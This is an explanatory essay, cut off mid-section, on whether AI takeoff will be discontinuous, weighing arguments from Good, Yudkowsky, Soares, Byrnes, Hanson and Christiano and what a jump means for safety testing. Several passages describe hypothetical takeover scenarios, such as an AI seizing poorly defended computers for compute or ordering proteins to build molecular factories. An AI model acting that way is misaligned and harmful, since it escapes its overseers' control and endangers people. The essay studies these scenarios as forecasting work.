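# Discontinuous AI takeoff: the arguments, the evidence, and the effect on how developers work

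## What "takeoff" and "discontinuous" mean

*Takeoff* means the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers have argued for decades about how long that period would last and how smooth it would be. Some expect a *discontinuity*, or jump, in which AI advances well above the earlier trend. Others expect a *fast but continuous takeoff*, in which progress speeds up greatly but stays in line with the computing power, data and research effort that go into it. Still others doubt that a takeoff will happen.

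The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design an even better machine, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the term now means a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, with years of advances made in months or less. The process behind it, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more, is called *recursive self-improvement*. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses that name very broadly, including for cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fade. In this sense, recursive self-improvement can be well under way without leading to an intelligence explosion.

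Much of the dispute is about words. "Fast" and "sudden" each have several meanings, so two people who expect the same events can still disagree about whether takeoff will be fast or sudden.

### How AI systems are built and improved

Today's leading systems are neural networks, made of many layers of simple processing units with adjustable connections between them. Developers train a network on examples instead of writing down how it should translate a sentence or fix a bug. The training procedure adjusts the connections whenever the output is wrong.

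The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, describes the usual steps in developing an AI model. Developers first collect and clean the data. They then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which gives it a broad base of knowledge. In post-training they refine it, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Finally they combine it with other software and either release it to customers or use it inside the company, so a company can work with a system that nobody outside has seen.

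Computing power ("compute"), data and algorithms directly drive AI progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets have grown about two and a half times a year. Better algorithms have also cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. Together, the compute and algorithm gains have been equivalent to a ten- to thirtyfold annual increase in compute with unchanged algorithms. Newer systems also perform better when they use more compute to answer each question.

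Algorithms come from research, so research effort belongs on the list of *inputs* too. What makes it possible to speak of a trend against inputs at all is that the relationship has been fairly regular. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the error of language models falls along a smooth curve as compute, data and model size grow, over a range of six orders of magnitude. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, review this and later work of the same kind. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.)

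*AI research automation* means that AI systems do the work of the people who build AI systems. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide that work into four activities:

- coming up with research ideas and deciding which to pursue
- designing experiments, which includes writing code and gathering data
- running the experiments, and watching large training runs for signs of failure
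- analysing the results, which feed new ideas

Automation comes in degrees. A company may use AI only to suggest hypotheses, or it may hand all four activities to teams of artificial researchers. Between these extremes, people spend less time writing code and more time checking that the AI set up the experiment correctly.

Automation could change research effort more abruptly than any other input. A company needs years to recruit and train a thousand good researchers, but it can run a thousand copies of an automated one as soon as it has the chips, and the copies work around the clock. But experiments also use chips, which may create a *compute bottleneck*, a limit on progress that arises because extra researchers cannot replace the computing power experiments need.

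Even without that limit, the loop might not accelerate. In Shah and colleagues' simple model, acceleration depends on the *returns to research effort*, *r*, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. More efficient AI can do more research on the same chips. A fully automated loop speeds up if *r* is above 1, because each round of improvement supplies more than enough effort for the next, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

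### Four ways to measure a takeoff

**Elapsed time.** In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, a slow takeoff on his scale lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, notes that the speed affects which responses are feasible. For example, a legislature could act during a takeoff that lasts a decade, but would not have time to if it lasted an afternoon.

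The length of a takeoff from AGI to superintelligence is hard to measure because both endpoints are, as Ajeya Cotra writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence, "very slippery". Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a milder version of it in mind, so they predict a longer takeoff. Cotra would rather look at physical technology, and ask how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft would make in each calendar year if AI automated all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On the classic fast view, AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months while the physical world hardly changes, and then centuries' worth of technology arrives in months, weeks or days. On what Cotra calls the slow view, the world still becomes unrecognisable within years.

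**Economic output.** The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different test in 2018. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.) The word "slow" is misleading, because a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent pace of the world economy, and a one-year doubling means 100%. Christiano expects this kind of fast but continuous takeoff because weaker AI systems should transform the economy before the strongest ones arrive.

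This test is convenient because statisticians already measure output. But *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that it can give the wrong answer about AI, because AI may be too small a part of the economy to show up until late. Suppose the rest of the economy stays at 100 units, while the part that AI produces starts at 0.5 and grows tenfold every year. Total output is then 100.5, 105, 150 and 600 in successive years. It quadruples in the last year without having doubled over any earlier four-year period, so this counts as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though AI's growth rate never changed.

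The opposite error is also possible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares Bostrom's and Christiano's definitions and notes that they can diverge if rapid gains happen inside laboratories before deployment. Capability could then rise quickly enough to count as a fast takeoff by Bostrom's definition while the output figures showed nothing unusual.

**Years of earlier progress.** AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, compares a single advance with the trend before it. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines the size of a discontinuity as the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. Ratings of chess programs, for instance, show a discontinuity of a bit over five years in 2007. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation*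 calls a jump of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and one of 100 years or more "large", and found that jumps above ten years were rare.

AI Impacts concedes that choosing which curve to extrapolate takes judgement. The group also excludes metrics that start from zero, because otherwise the first scooter of a given brand would count as infinitely many years of progress. The size of a discontinuity also depends on how steep the trend already was. A tenfold gain equals about 34 years of progress on a metric that had been growing 7% a year, but less than a year and a half on one that had been growing fivefold a year, as training compute has. At that faster rate, a ten-year jump would require a gain of nearly ten-million-fold. In a field that moves this quickly, an advance can disrupt everyone's plans and still fall far short of a "moderate" discontinuity.

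**Time or inputs.** All three measures plot capability against time, but it can also be plotted against inputs, such as cumulative research effort. Suppose an index of AI capability has risen 15 points a year with constant research effort, then gains 150 points in one year. In case A, developers raised their effort tenfold that year, so the jump appears only on the graph against time. In case B, effort stayed constant and one new method added the 150 points, so the jump appears on both graphs.

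| | Research effort | Gain in the year | Gain per unit of effort | Against the calendar | Against inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier years | 1 | 15 | 15 | on trend | on trend |
| Case A | 10 | 150 | 15 | jump | on trend |
| Case B | 1 | 150 | 150 | jump | jump |

Someone who sees only the yearly scores cannot tell the two cases apart, because both show ten years of progress in one year. But in case A, ten times the work produced ten times the progress, so anyone who knew about the extra effort could have predicted the result.

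Case A is roughly what an intelligence explosion would look like if research automation drove it. As AI systems do more of the research, total research effort multiplies, and capability rises rapidly over calendar time while staying on its curve against inputs. AI Impacts similarly argues that this feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last, but could seem much like one to humans. Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on the same distinction. In it, Shah and colleagues assume that progress is approximately smooth against inputs, but make no such assumption about calendar time.

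The example simplifies real research in two ways. First, it assumes that ten times the effort gives ten times the progress, but people working on the same problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect, and the growth model that Ord discusses represents it by making progress proportional to effort raised to a power λ of at most 1. If λ is one half, a tenfold rise in effort should yield only about 47 points in the year. A gain of 150 would then be a jump relative to inputs as well, so how we classify case A depends on our estimate of λ.

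The other simplification is the index. Leo Gao, an AI safety researcher, notes in *takes on takeoff* that smooth changes in inputs can produce sudden jumps in some downstream measure. If a task has ten steps that must all go right, raising a system's reliability on each step from 80% to 95% raises its success rate on the whole task from 11% to 60%. Whether that counts as a jump depends on whether one cares about the steps or the task, and users generally care about the task.

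### Why a jump matters to a developer

Developers learn most of what they know about a new system's safety from earlier systems. Gao's main worry about discontinuities is that methods for keeping AI in line with its developers' intentions may stop working after one. Good results beforehand would then create a false sense of security. Some methods rely on gradual progress. For example, a plan for each AI system to supervise a slightly smarter successor fails when the successor is much smarter.

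Case A is easier for the company in this respect because the index passes through every value on its way up. The company can test at 15 points, fix what it finds, and test again at 30. In case B, the company never has a system at 30 or 90 points on which it could discover that a safeguard has begun to fail.

If moderately capable systems cause moderate harm, that harm also serves as a warning, giving people a chance to react before highly capable systems exist. A jump shortens the interval between warning and disaster, and Gao allows that the interval might even be negative, with the warning coming after the disaster. This matters for the *safety frameworks* that AI companies publish, which set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are due. Safeguards take time to build, so a company has to predict when its systems will reach a threshold. In case A it can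 extrapolate from its own research effort, but in case B it finds out only when the test results come in.

In case A, however, people have much less calendar time to react. A company that used to test once a year, after every 15-point gain, would now have to test about every five weeks to catch each gain of that size. Engineers might manage that, particularly if AI does much of the testing. Ord doubts that everything else would keep pace. He says faster AI development could outpace safety research, deliberation within the company, and society's ability to understand and respond, among other things.

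Smooth progress can also look like sudden jumps to people outside the company. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would allow larger jumps in capability from one model release to the next, and so deprive society of the chance to learn from systems of intermediate power. If the company in case A releases one model a year, the public sees a gap of 150 points between consecutive models, just as in case B. But in case A, unlike in case B, the company could have built, tested and released the models in between.

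## The case for a sudden jump

### Good's two claims

I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion six years before the 1965 paper that made the idea famous. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), based on a lecture at IBM, he imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Good thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

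Good also guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful "until it is somewhere near to the critical size". If so, the world would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. Good favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gives another reason to expect no pause at the human level. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since having children is an easier way to make human brains. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical. But he thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine, far better than any human at all intellectual work, for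 twice the cost. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

The explosion and the critical size are separate claims. The explosion requires only fast progress, as in case A of the earlier example, because each machine adds to the research effort behind the next. A critical size implies a jump relative to inputs, because heavy spending achieves almost nothing just below that size and slightly more spending achieves a great deal. The critical size now looks wrong as a general rule about AI, since companies have for years sold useful AI systems that fall far short of ultraintelligence. It might still hold for some other kind of AI.

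### Yudkowsky's five sources of discontinuity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the case further in 2008, during a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to speed up the economy as a whole. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could improve fast enough to get far ahead of everyone else, and listed five things that might make its progress discontinuous: cascades, cycles, insight, recursion and "magic".

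In a cascade, one advance opens the way to another of a different kind. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, uses farming as an example. Farmers stayed in one place and traded repeatedly, so they needed records of debts, and the records led to writing. Their surpluses also fed cities, where a person could spend a whole life thinking about one subject. A series of such advances can look like a jump relative to inputs, even if the effort behind it stays constant. Yudkowsky admits that it seems very hard to predict which advances will cascade.

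A cycle feeds its output back into its input. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. The reaction levels off if *k* is below 1 and keeps growing if it is above 1. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers, so its behaviour with 56 layers was a poor guide to its behaviour with 57. With *k* at 1.0006, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, long enough for the intensity to rise about 16,000-fold.

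The length of each round matters as much as *k* does. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, and that the Chicago pile needed them to keep growing. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same *k* on their own, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, a round of improvement that needs a new chip factory takes years, while a round of rewriting its own software might take hours. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour, with the gains reinvested, grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold once a year. Yudkowsky therefore expects an intelligence explosion to run mainly on better software and on chips that already exist. This kind of cycle depends on short rounds and doesn't require progress to jump relative to inputs.

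An insight makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. Yudkowsky contrasts this with imaginary creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to things, then to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on, until the special cases cover nearly everything they meet and general addition no longer offers any advantage. A developer who found the AI equivalent of general addition could overtake rivals who were still collecting special cases. That would be a jump relative to inputs, like case B in the earlier example.

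Recursion means that an AI improves its own ability to make improvements. *Recursion, Magic*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, begins with an example of recursion that levels off, an optimising compiler, which is a program that makes other programs run faster. Suppose one makes itself 20% faster and spends the time it saves looking for more improvements. The next version is 24% faster than the original and the one after that 24.8%, but the total speedup never passes 25%, because each gain is only a fifth of the one before.

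EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, could change its own rules of thumb, including the rules for changing rules, and it became champion of a war game called Traveller. But its improvements stopped leading to enough new ones, even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky's explanation is that EURISKO could rewrite itself but lacked the insight that humans have. Humans cannot rewrite their brains, so an AI with both abilities would be something new. That is a fair reason not to treat EURISKO as decisive evidence against a sudden jump, but the argument still has no example of a program that kept improving itself.

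Yudkowsky uses "magic" to mean unknown unknowns. Victorians who tried to imagine the future would have mentioned flying machines but not nanotechnology, and a mind smarter than ours should surprise us at least as much. Surprises can also be disappointing, as when physicists discovered that nothing can travel faster than light. Yudkowsky answers that a capable agent will take the good opportunities and ignore the bad ones, so uncertainty raises its expected returns. It is hard to see what could count as evidence against this. Yudkowsky acknowledges the problem and says that unknown unknowns add little to what he already believed.

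### A threshold for self-improvement

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky reduces the dispute to one quantity, the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much intelligence an AI gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself.

In an "intelligence fizzle", each gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power. Developers might build an AI as good as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that millions of copies achieve little more than one does. In an "intelligence combustion", AI does a growing share of the world's intellectual work and economic growth speeds up gradually, with no single system dominating. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who predicted that the world economy would eventually double every one to twelve months.

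In an "intelligence explosion" scenario, one AI rewrites its software, buys or steals more computing power, and learns to predict protein structures. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories, which make proteins that it uses to build molecular factories and faster processors. But AlphaFold, a specialised Google DeepMind system, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020 without being anywhere near superintelligent, so that ability was a poor marker of how close an explosion was.

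Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (December 2008) argues that a self-improvement loop should either peter out or go "FOOM", his word for a runaway explosion. A gentle takeoff would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he considers unlikely. One reader objected that compound growth can have any rate, so there is no natural line between fast and slow. Yudkowsky answered a similar objection by saying that only a small part of the range of possible speeds would be manageable for humans.

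That argument would be persuasive only if we had no idea where in the range the loop would start. The reader who raised the similar objection also pointed out that humans do all the early work on an AI, and that for a time it depends on the human economy for parts. The loop therefore starts at a human pace and has to accelerate from there. The equations for how quickly it could accelerate come later, with the mathematical models.

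Yudkowsky also asks how capable an AI must be before its improvements sustain themselves. He thinks it needs far less than Good's ultraintelligence. Natural selection produced human intelligence with no foresight, though it may have taken 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. An AI much less clever than a computer scientist could still succeed if it tried far more ideas than people can and used each improvement to find the next. If many fast copies of von Neumann could not build a better AI, however, neither could we. Yudkowsky's median guess for the capability required is between an improved compiler and those copies of von Neumann.

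Whether crossing the threshold counts as a jump relative to inputs depends on whose effort one includes. If human researchers are the only input, capability suddenly leaves its trend, as the pile did at the 57th layer. But the AI's own work should also count as research effort, and including it makes this another instance of case A.

### A missing component

A machine with one gear missing may do nothing until someone adds it. *Hard Takeoff* suggests that general intelligence could work similarly, with a few final changes turning a mediocre system into an extraordinary one. Yudkowsky proposes candidates for the last change, such as a brain's ability to model and control itself. The analogy cannot be exact for evolution, because every one of our ancestors had to function well enough to survive. It may suit AI better, because engineers are freer than evolution to build something that does not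 work yet.

A system that can do nine of the ten steps in a research project completes no projects by itself. A small improvement that supplies the tenth step would let it complete many. Output would then jump relative to inputs if we count finished projects, though perhaps not if we count steps. In practice, a person could do the tenth step in the meantime, so most of the value would arrive earlier. The jump is more worrying when nobody knows which step is missing.

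Yudkowsky expects a particularly large jump when an AI learns to do AI theory. The AI would have to understand the subject well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on it, not just change its own code.

### An overhang

An overhang exists when one ingredient of AI is already plentiful but a lack of another limits progress. In 2008, Yudkowsky noted that processors ran at about two billion cycles a second, while neurons fired perhaps a hundred times a second. If developers just hadn't worked out how to use this speed for thinking, the right algorithm would let an AI think at computer speed almost at once. There could also be an overhang of knowledge if scientists have gathered data whose implications they have missed. Both kinds would produce a jump relative to inputs, because one idea that took little work to find would put all the accumulated hardware or data to use.

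A sudden gain in resources works differently. Yudkowsky imagines an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements to itself. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or legally rents a great many, and has 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, the planned improvements take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement runs on all the new hardware. Capability jumps over time because computing power has jumped, but the gain need not be unusual relative to the inputs.

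These overhangs have changed since 2008. Developers now train models on vast numbers of chips, so AI no longer runs on a tiny fraction of the easily available hardware. But if today's algorithms use those chips inefficiently, every new data centre adds computing power that a better algorithm could exploit as soon as someone discovers it.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The best-known argument for a jump is an analogy with human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor only a few million years ago, and their brains still have much the same structure, though the human brain is about four times as large. Yet humans can do things that chimpanzees cannot, such as land on the Moon. If such modest changes to the brain made so large a difference in ability, a modest change to an AI might do the same.

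*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* uses the same history to argue more narrowly that intelligence does not become steeply harder to improve as it approaches the human level. One piece of evidence is brain size. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, evolution would favor the energy saving and the brain would shrink. Our ancestors' brains grew, so better mental "software" must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

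Yudkowsky also notes that it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. Improvement does not seem to have slowed down, although this is hard to measure from fossils. It may still have become harder, with natural selection making up for this by favouring intelligence more strongly.

The mathematics of evolution limits how much that explanation can account for. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has roughly a 2*s* chance of spreading through a population of *N* individuals, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations, while one with a 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and takes almost 9,000. So brains could not have kept improving quickly if each mutation had brought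 only a tiny benefit. Yudkowsky does allow that a small gain in intelligence could have brought a disproportionate gain in offspring if everyone preferred the cleverest mates.

But much of our advantage over chimpanzees may come from talking to each other. There are far more of us, and we can build on what earlier generations learned. A species acquires language only once, so the next improvement in brains might not bring a comparable gain. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only a little past the threshold of sharing knowledge, and that AIs able to copy skills directly to each other would share it far better than we do. He concedes that going from no sharing to some could still matter more than all the later improvements.

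Paul Christiano first made a different objection in 2018, according to *Changing selection pressures argument*, a wiki entry on the debate. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science or at accumulating culture. It began to favour such abilities strongly only in the human line, and they then improved quickly. Humans are also better than chimpanzees at the things evolution did select chimpanzees for, but by a much smaller margin. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful from the beginning, so they should pick up the early, partial gains that evolution passed over, and progress should be smoother.

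Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) named this objection and questioned it. The objection assumes that evolution passed over something valuable. A comment on Ngo's post suggests instead that a little culture might be nearly worthless to an animal that is not already close to human in other ways. If that is true, the jump comes from the nature of minds rather than from an oversight by evolution, and developers will encounter it too. If it is false, many species, including chimpanzees, should be able to benefit from a bit more culture without bigger brains or better social skills.

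Christiano's objection also assumes that developers will not have blind spots of their own. But they can select only for what they know how to measure, and they may not recognise the early form of an important ability. The objection needs both assumptions to hold. If we give the first a 50% chance and the second 30%, and treat them as independent, it has a 15% chance of succeeding. Even so, Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, partly because the evolutionary argument is speculative and covers few of the relevant considerations.

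I would give the objection a better chance than that, because developers have one large advantage over evolution that bears on both assumptions. Language models learn from humanity's accumulated writing, so they begin with much of what culture gave our ancestors. The human case is reasonable evidence that progress in AI won't fizzle out at about our level of intelligence, but much weaker evidence that AI will jump.

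### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, gave the evolutionary argument a new form in 2022. He expects an AI's abilities to start generalising far beyond its training at some point, which he called the "sharp left turn". The AI would then master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without having practised its most impressive feats specifically. Humans likewise learned to build rockets, although natural selection never rewarded them for it. The danger is that the AI's good behaviour will not generalise along with its abilities. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, but humans used their intelligence to invent contraception.

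Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejects the comparison with human evolution in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* In his account, animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it is lost when they die because they pass on little besides their genes. Humans found a way to pass on what they had learned, so the results of this fast learning began to accumulate. Pope argues that AI training already keeps what the system learns, so AI has no similar gain left to make.

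Pope's account is slightly oversimplified, because chimpanzees do learn some skills from one another, such as cracking nuts. AI systems also still lose some of what they learn. A model may work out something useful during one task and have no access to it in the next unless someone saves it. A good way to accumulate such discoveries could bring a large gain, but developers know about this weakness and can work on it gradually, which evolution could not do.

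Soares's argument for a sharp left turn depends on ability spreading across fields faster than developers can notice and correct failures in the AI's behaviour. This could happen without a sudden jump in ability relative to inputs. General skills could improve smoothly until they were good enough for many fields at once, just as steady gains on each step can suddenly make a ten-step task achievable.

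### A new paradigm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, predicts a jump in AI capability relative to inputs. *Foom & Doom* (2025) argues that superintelligence will come from a new kind of AI, closer to the learning algorithm of the human cortex than to today's language models. Language models get a head start by imitating people, which makes them useful well before they can figure everything out themselves. A brain-like system would have no such head start and might look like a toy until it was nearly finished. Byrnes guesses that going from its first impressive results to superintelligence might take only thirty person-years of research, or even less.

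This is Good's idea of a critical size, applied to one particular kind of machine. Byrnes expects the new algorithm to need far less computing power than current methods, which would create a hardware overhang. A small group might then overtake companies with vastly more chips and staff, and neither those companies' spending nor their models' progress would give much warning.

The human brain proves that an efficient learning algorithm is possible, but not that an unfinished version would be useless, which a sudden jump requires. A mouse's brain is a working intermediate, although no company would pay much for an artificial one. Progress in language models also makes the scenario less abrupt. Better models leave a smaller gap between themselves and whatever replaces them, and are more likely to help find the replacement. Their help could make the new paradigm arrive sooner, but in a world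 that already had very capable AI.

### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies much less on a sudden jump than Yudkowsky's earlier work. They think the outcome of building superintelligence is easy to predict, even though the path to it is not. If anyone builds it with methods like today's, they argue, it will have goals nobody intended, and humanity will not survive. A threshold like the one between chimpanzees and humans would make this happen faster, but their conclusion does not depend on one.

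Even a slow takeoff would leave developers with the same problem. They can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and must then trust those methods on the first system strong enough to do so. If the methods fail then, developers get no second attempt. More time would help only if they used it to find methods that still work on systems that strong, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not think anyone is close to having such methods.

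## The case for fast but continuous progress

Many who expect AI to speed up its own development still think a jump relative to inputs is unlikely. They argue less from theories of intelligence than from how technology usually develops, with many people pursuing the same goal and profiting from partial successes.

### Hanson's many small innovations

In the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson expected the AI revolution to resemble the Industrial Revolution. As Scott Alexander summarises the idea in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), various people invent and improve technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention gives others something to build on, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. The world changes completely, but nobody can name the moment when industrialisation happened.

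On this view, a powerful AI would contain thousands of improvements made by different firms. A firm that found one would gain an edge in its own line of work, but it would have to buy or copy the rest, and its rivals could do the same. For a single AI to outpace everyone else, its discoveries would have to outweigh those of the rest of the world combined. Hanson expected growth to be extraordinary but widely shared.

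Parts of Hanson's argument now look wrong. He expected the first human-level AIs to be uploads, human brains copied into computers, but machine learning has advanced much faster than uploading. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of a later debate, Yudkowsky also mocks Hanson's expectation that AI would stay split into specialised systems. One language model can now translate, write programs and solve mathematics problems. But its developer still depends on chips, data and training methods from many other organisations, so Hanson's claim that progress comes from many small contributions still holds, even for a general system.

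### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano gave the gradual view a form better suited to machine learning in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He starts from the claim that a slightly worse version of almost any invention is easier to build than the invention itself. If many people want the invention, and the worse version is nearly as valuable, someone will build the worse version first. Christiano's biggest exception is nuclear weapons, because a bomb with too little uranium to sustain a chain reaction produces no nuclear explosion.

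Christiano then applies this to AI, arguing that a system slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent AI would also transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. If the best AI could make the economy grow by 100% a year, a weaker one might make it grow by 50%, and would probably appear years earlier.

The most powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already changed. Its owner would face companies and armies that had been using systems nearly as good, and so would have much less of an advantage than if the same AI had appeared in 2018. The profit motive also supports the argument. Christiano argues that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much six months earlier on an AI that could only transform the world, because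 its owners would have had six months of enormous profits.

This is why Christiano says that a slower takeoff means faster progress. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2040. If it comes by a jump, 2037 might look fairly ordinary. On Christiano's view, the economy would already be growing faster than ever before in 2037. Yudkowsky calls this framing disingenuous because the date isn't fixed. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later too, so they may also expect the big effects later. Christiano is right about the years just before superintelligence, whenever it arrives.

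Christiano answers most arguments for a jump by asking what would happen just before it. If general-purpose reasoning is extremely useful, designers will put up with slow or expensive systems to get it early, so it will first appear in a weak form. Before any AI is great at improving itself, some AI will be mediocre at it. For the leap from chimpanzees to humans, he argues instead that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness (see the previous section).

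In the 2021 debate, Christiano suggested that AI might at some point double the speed of the whole field of AI research, then double it again in another six months, then in three, and so on. If every doubling took half as long as the one before, all the doublings after the first would fit into a year. This is certainly an intelligence explosion, but it starts at a human pace. AI overtakes human researchers when it contributes about as much as they do, and Christiano sees no reason why its abilities should be doubling every ten seconds at that point instead of every year or so.

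Suppose human researchers contribute 1 unit of progress a year, and AI contributes 0.1 units in the first year and doubles its contribution annually. Total progress is 1.1 units in the first year, then 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, 2.6 and 4.2, and its annual growth rate rises smoothly from 9% to 62%. If AI's contribution grew tenfold each year instead, the totals would be 1.1, 2 and 11. AI would then seem to overtake human researchers very suddenly, even though the curve is just as regular. So Christiano's expectation of about a year depends on AI not improving much faster by then than it was in 2021.

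Christiano never ruled out a fast takeoff. Alexander reports that he gave about a one-in-three chance of one by his own economic test, which is based on how quickly world output doubles. He gave only 10 to 20% to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagines. A fast takeoff by the economic test can happen without a jump relative to inputs. For example, Christiano thinks a fast takeoff is very likely if people refuse for a time to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then change their minds.

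### Why breakthroughs average out

The number of people working on AI also matters for a statistical reason. Suppose each research team contributes one unit of progress in an average year, but its results typically vary by a whole unit in either direction. A field with only one team will progress very unevenly from year to year. With 100 independent teams, good and bad luck mostly cancel, and the field's total typically varies by about 10%. With 10,000 teams, it varies by about 1%. In a field with many teams, a breakthrough by one of them hardly changes the total.

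Bottlenecks have a similar effect. If a research project has ten stages of equal length and an invention makes one of them instantaneous, the other nine still take as long as before, so research goes only 11% faster.

Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI system that only starts working once its developers learn a particular training trick. Christiano agrees that this happens all the time to individual projects, but he doesn't expect it at the leading edge, where developers have already made the easy improvements and very large gains are hard to find.

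AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is their main test case. Yudkowsky points out that it contained little new technology and still broke the trend in Go ability. Christiano thinks the break was smaller than Yudkowsky claims, only a few years of progress, and attributes it to the move from individual programmers to a large laboratory. He guesses that playing strength plotted against research spending would form a roughly regular curve. On this account, AlphaGo was a jump over time caused by a jump in inputs, like case A in the earlier example. A similar jump would be harder in an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars. Christiano says he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if an industry that had spent only $100 billion on research and development in its whole history then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

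One weakness of the averaging argument is that it assumes no single idea is worth as much as thousands of others. If the value of ideas varies enormously, the best one can account for most of the total, no matter how many teams there are.

It also depends on what counts as a field. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, many people were working on flight if one includes balloons and airships, but few were working on powered aeroplanes. After any surprise, one can say that the winning approach was its own small field. Christiano answers that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in important areas people notice it and invest well before it overtakes the old one. Outsiders may still see a jump if a company works in secret until it has something impressive.

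Removing a bottleneck can even cause a jump. Suppose AI has made nine of the ten stages instantaneous and humans still do the tenth, so research goes ten times faster than before. If a new AI then does the tenth stage in a hundredth of the time, research suddenly goes a thousand times faster than it originally did. Christiano expects AI to have been helping with the tenth stage for some time by then, so that humans are only modestly improving the result when they are replaced. That seems likely for stages that divide into smaller tasks, but less likely for a stage that depends on a single ability AI still lacks.

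### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky wrote his objections to "Takeoff speeds" as he read it on 14 September 2021, and then argued with Christiano in a chat channel. He accepts that something slightly worse usually comes first. For example, the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction could almost do so an hour earlier. But he denies that a system with 95% of the technology will have even 10% of the impact.

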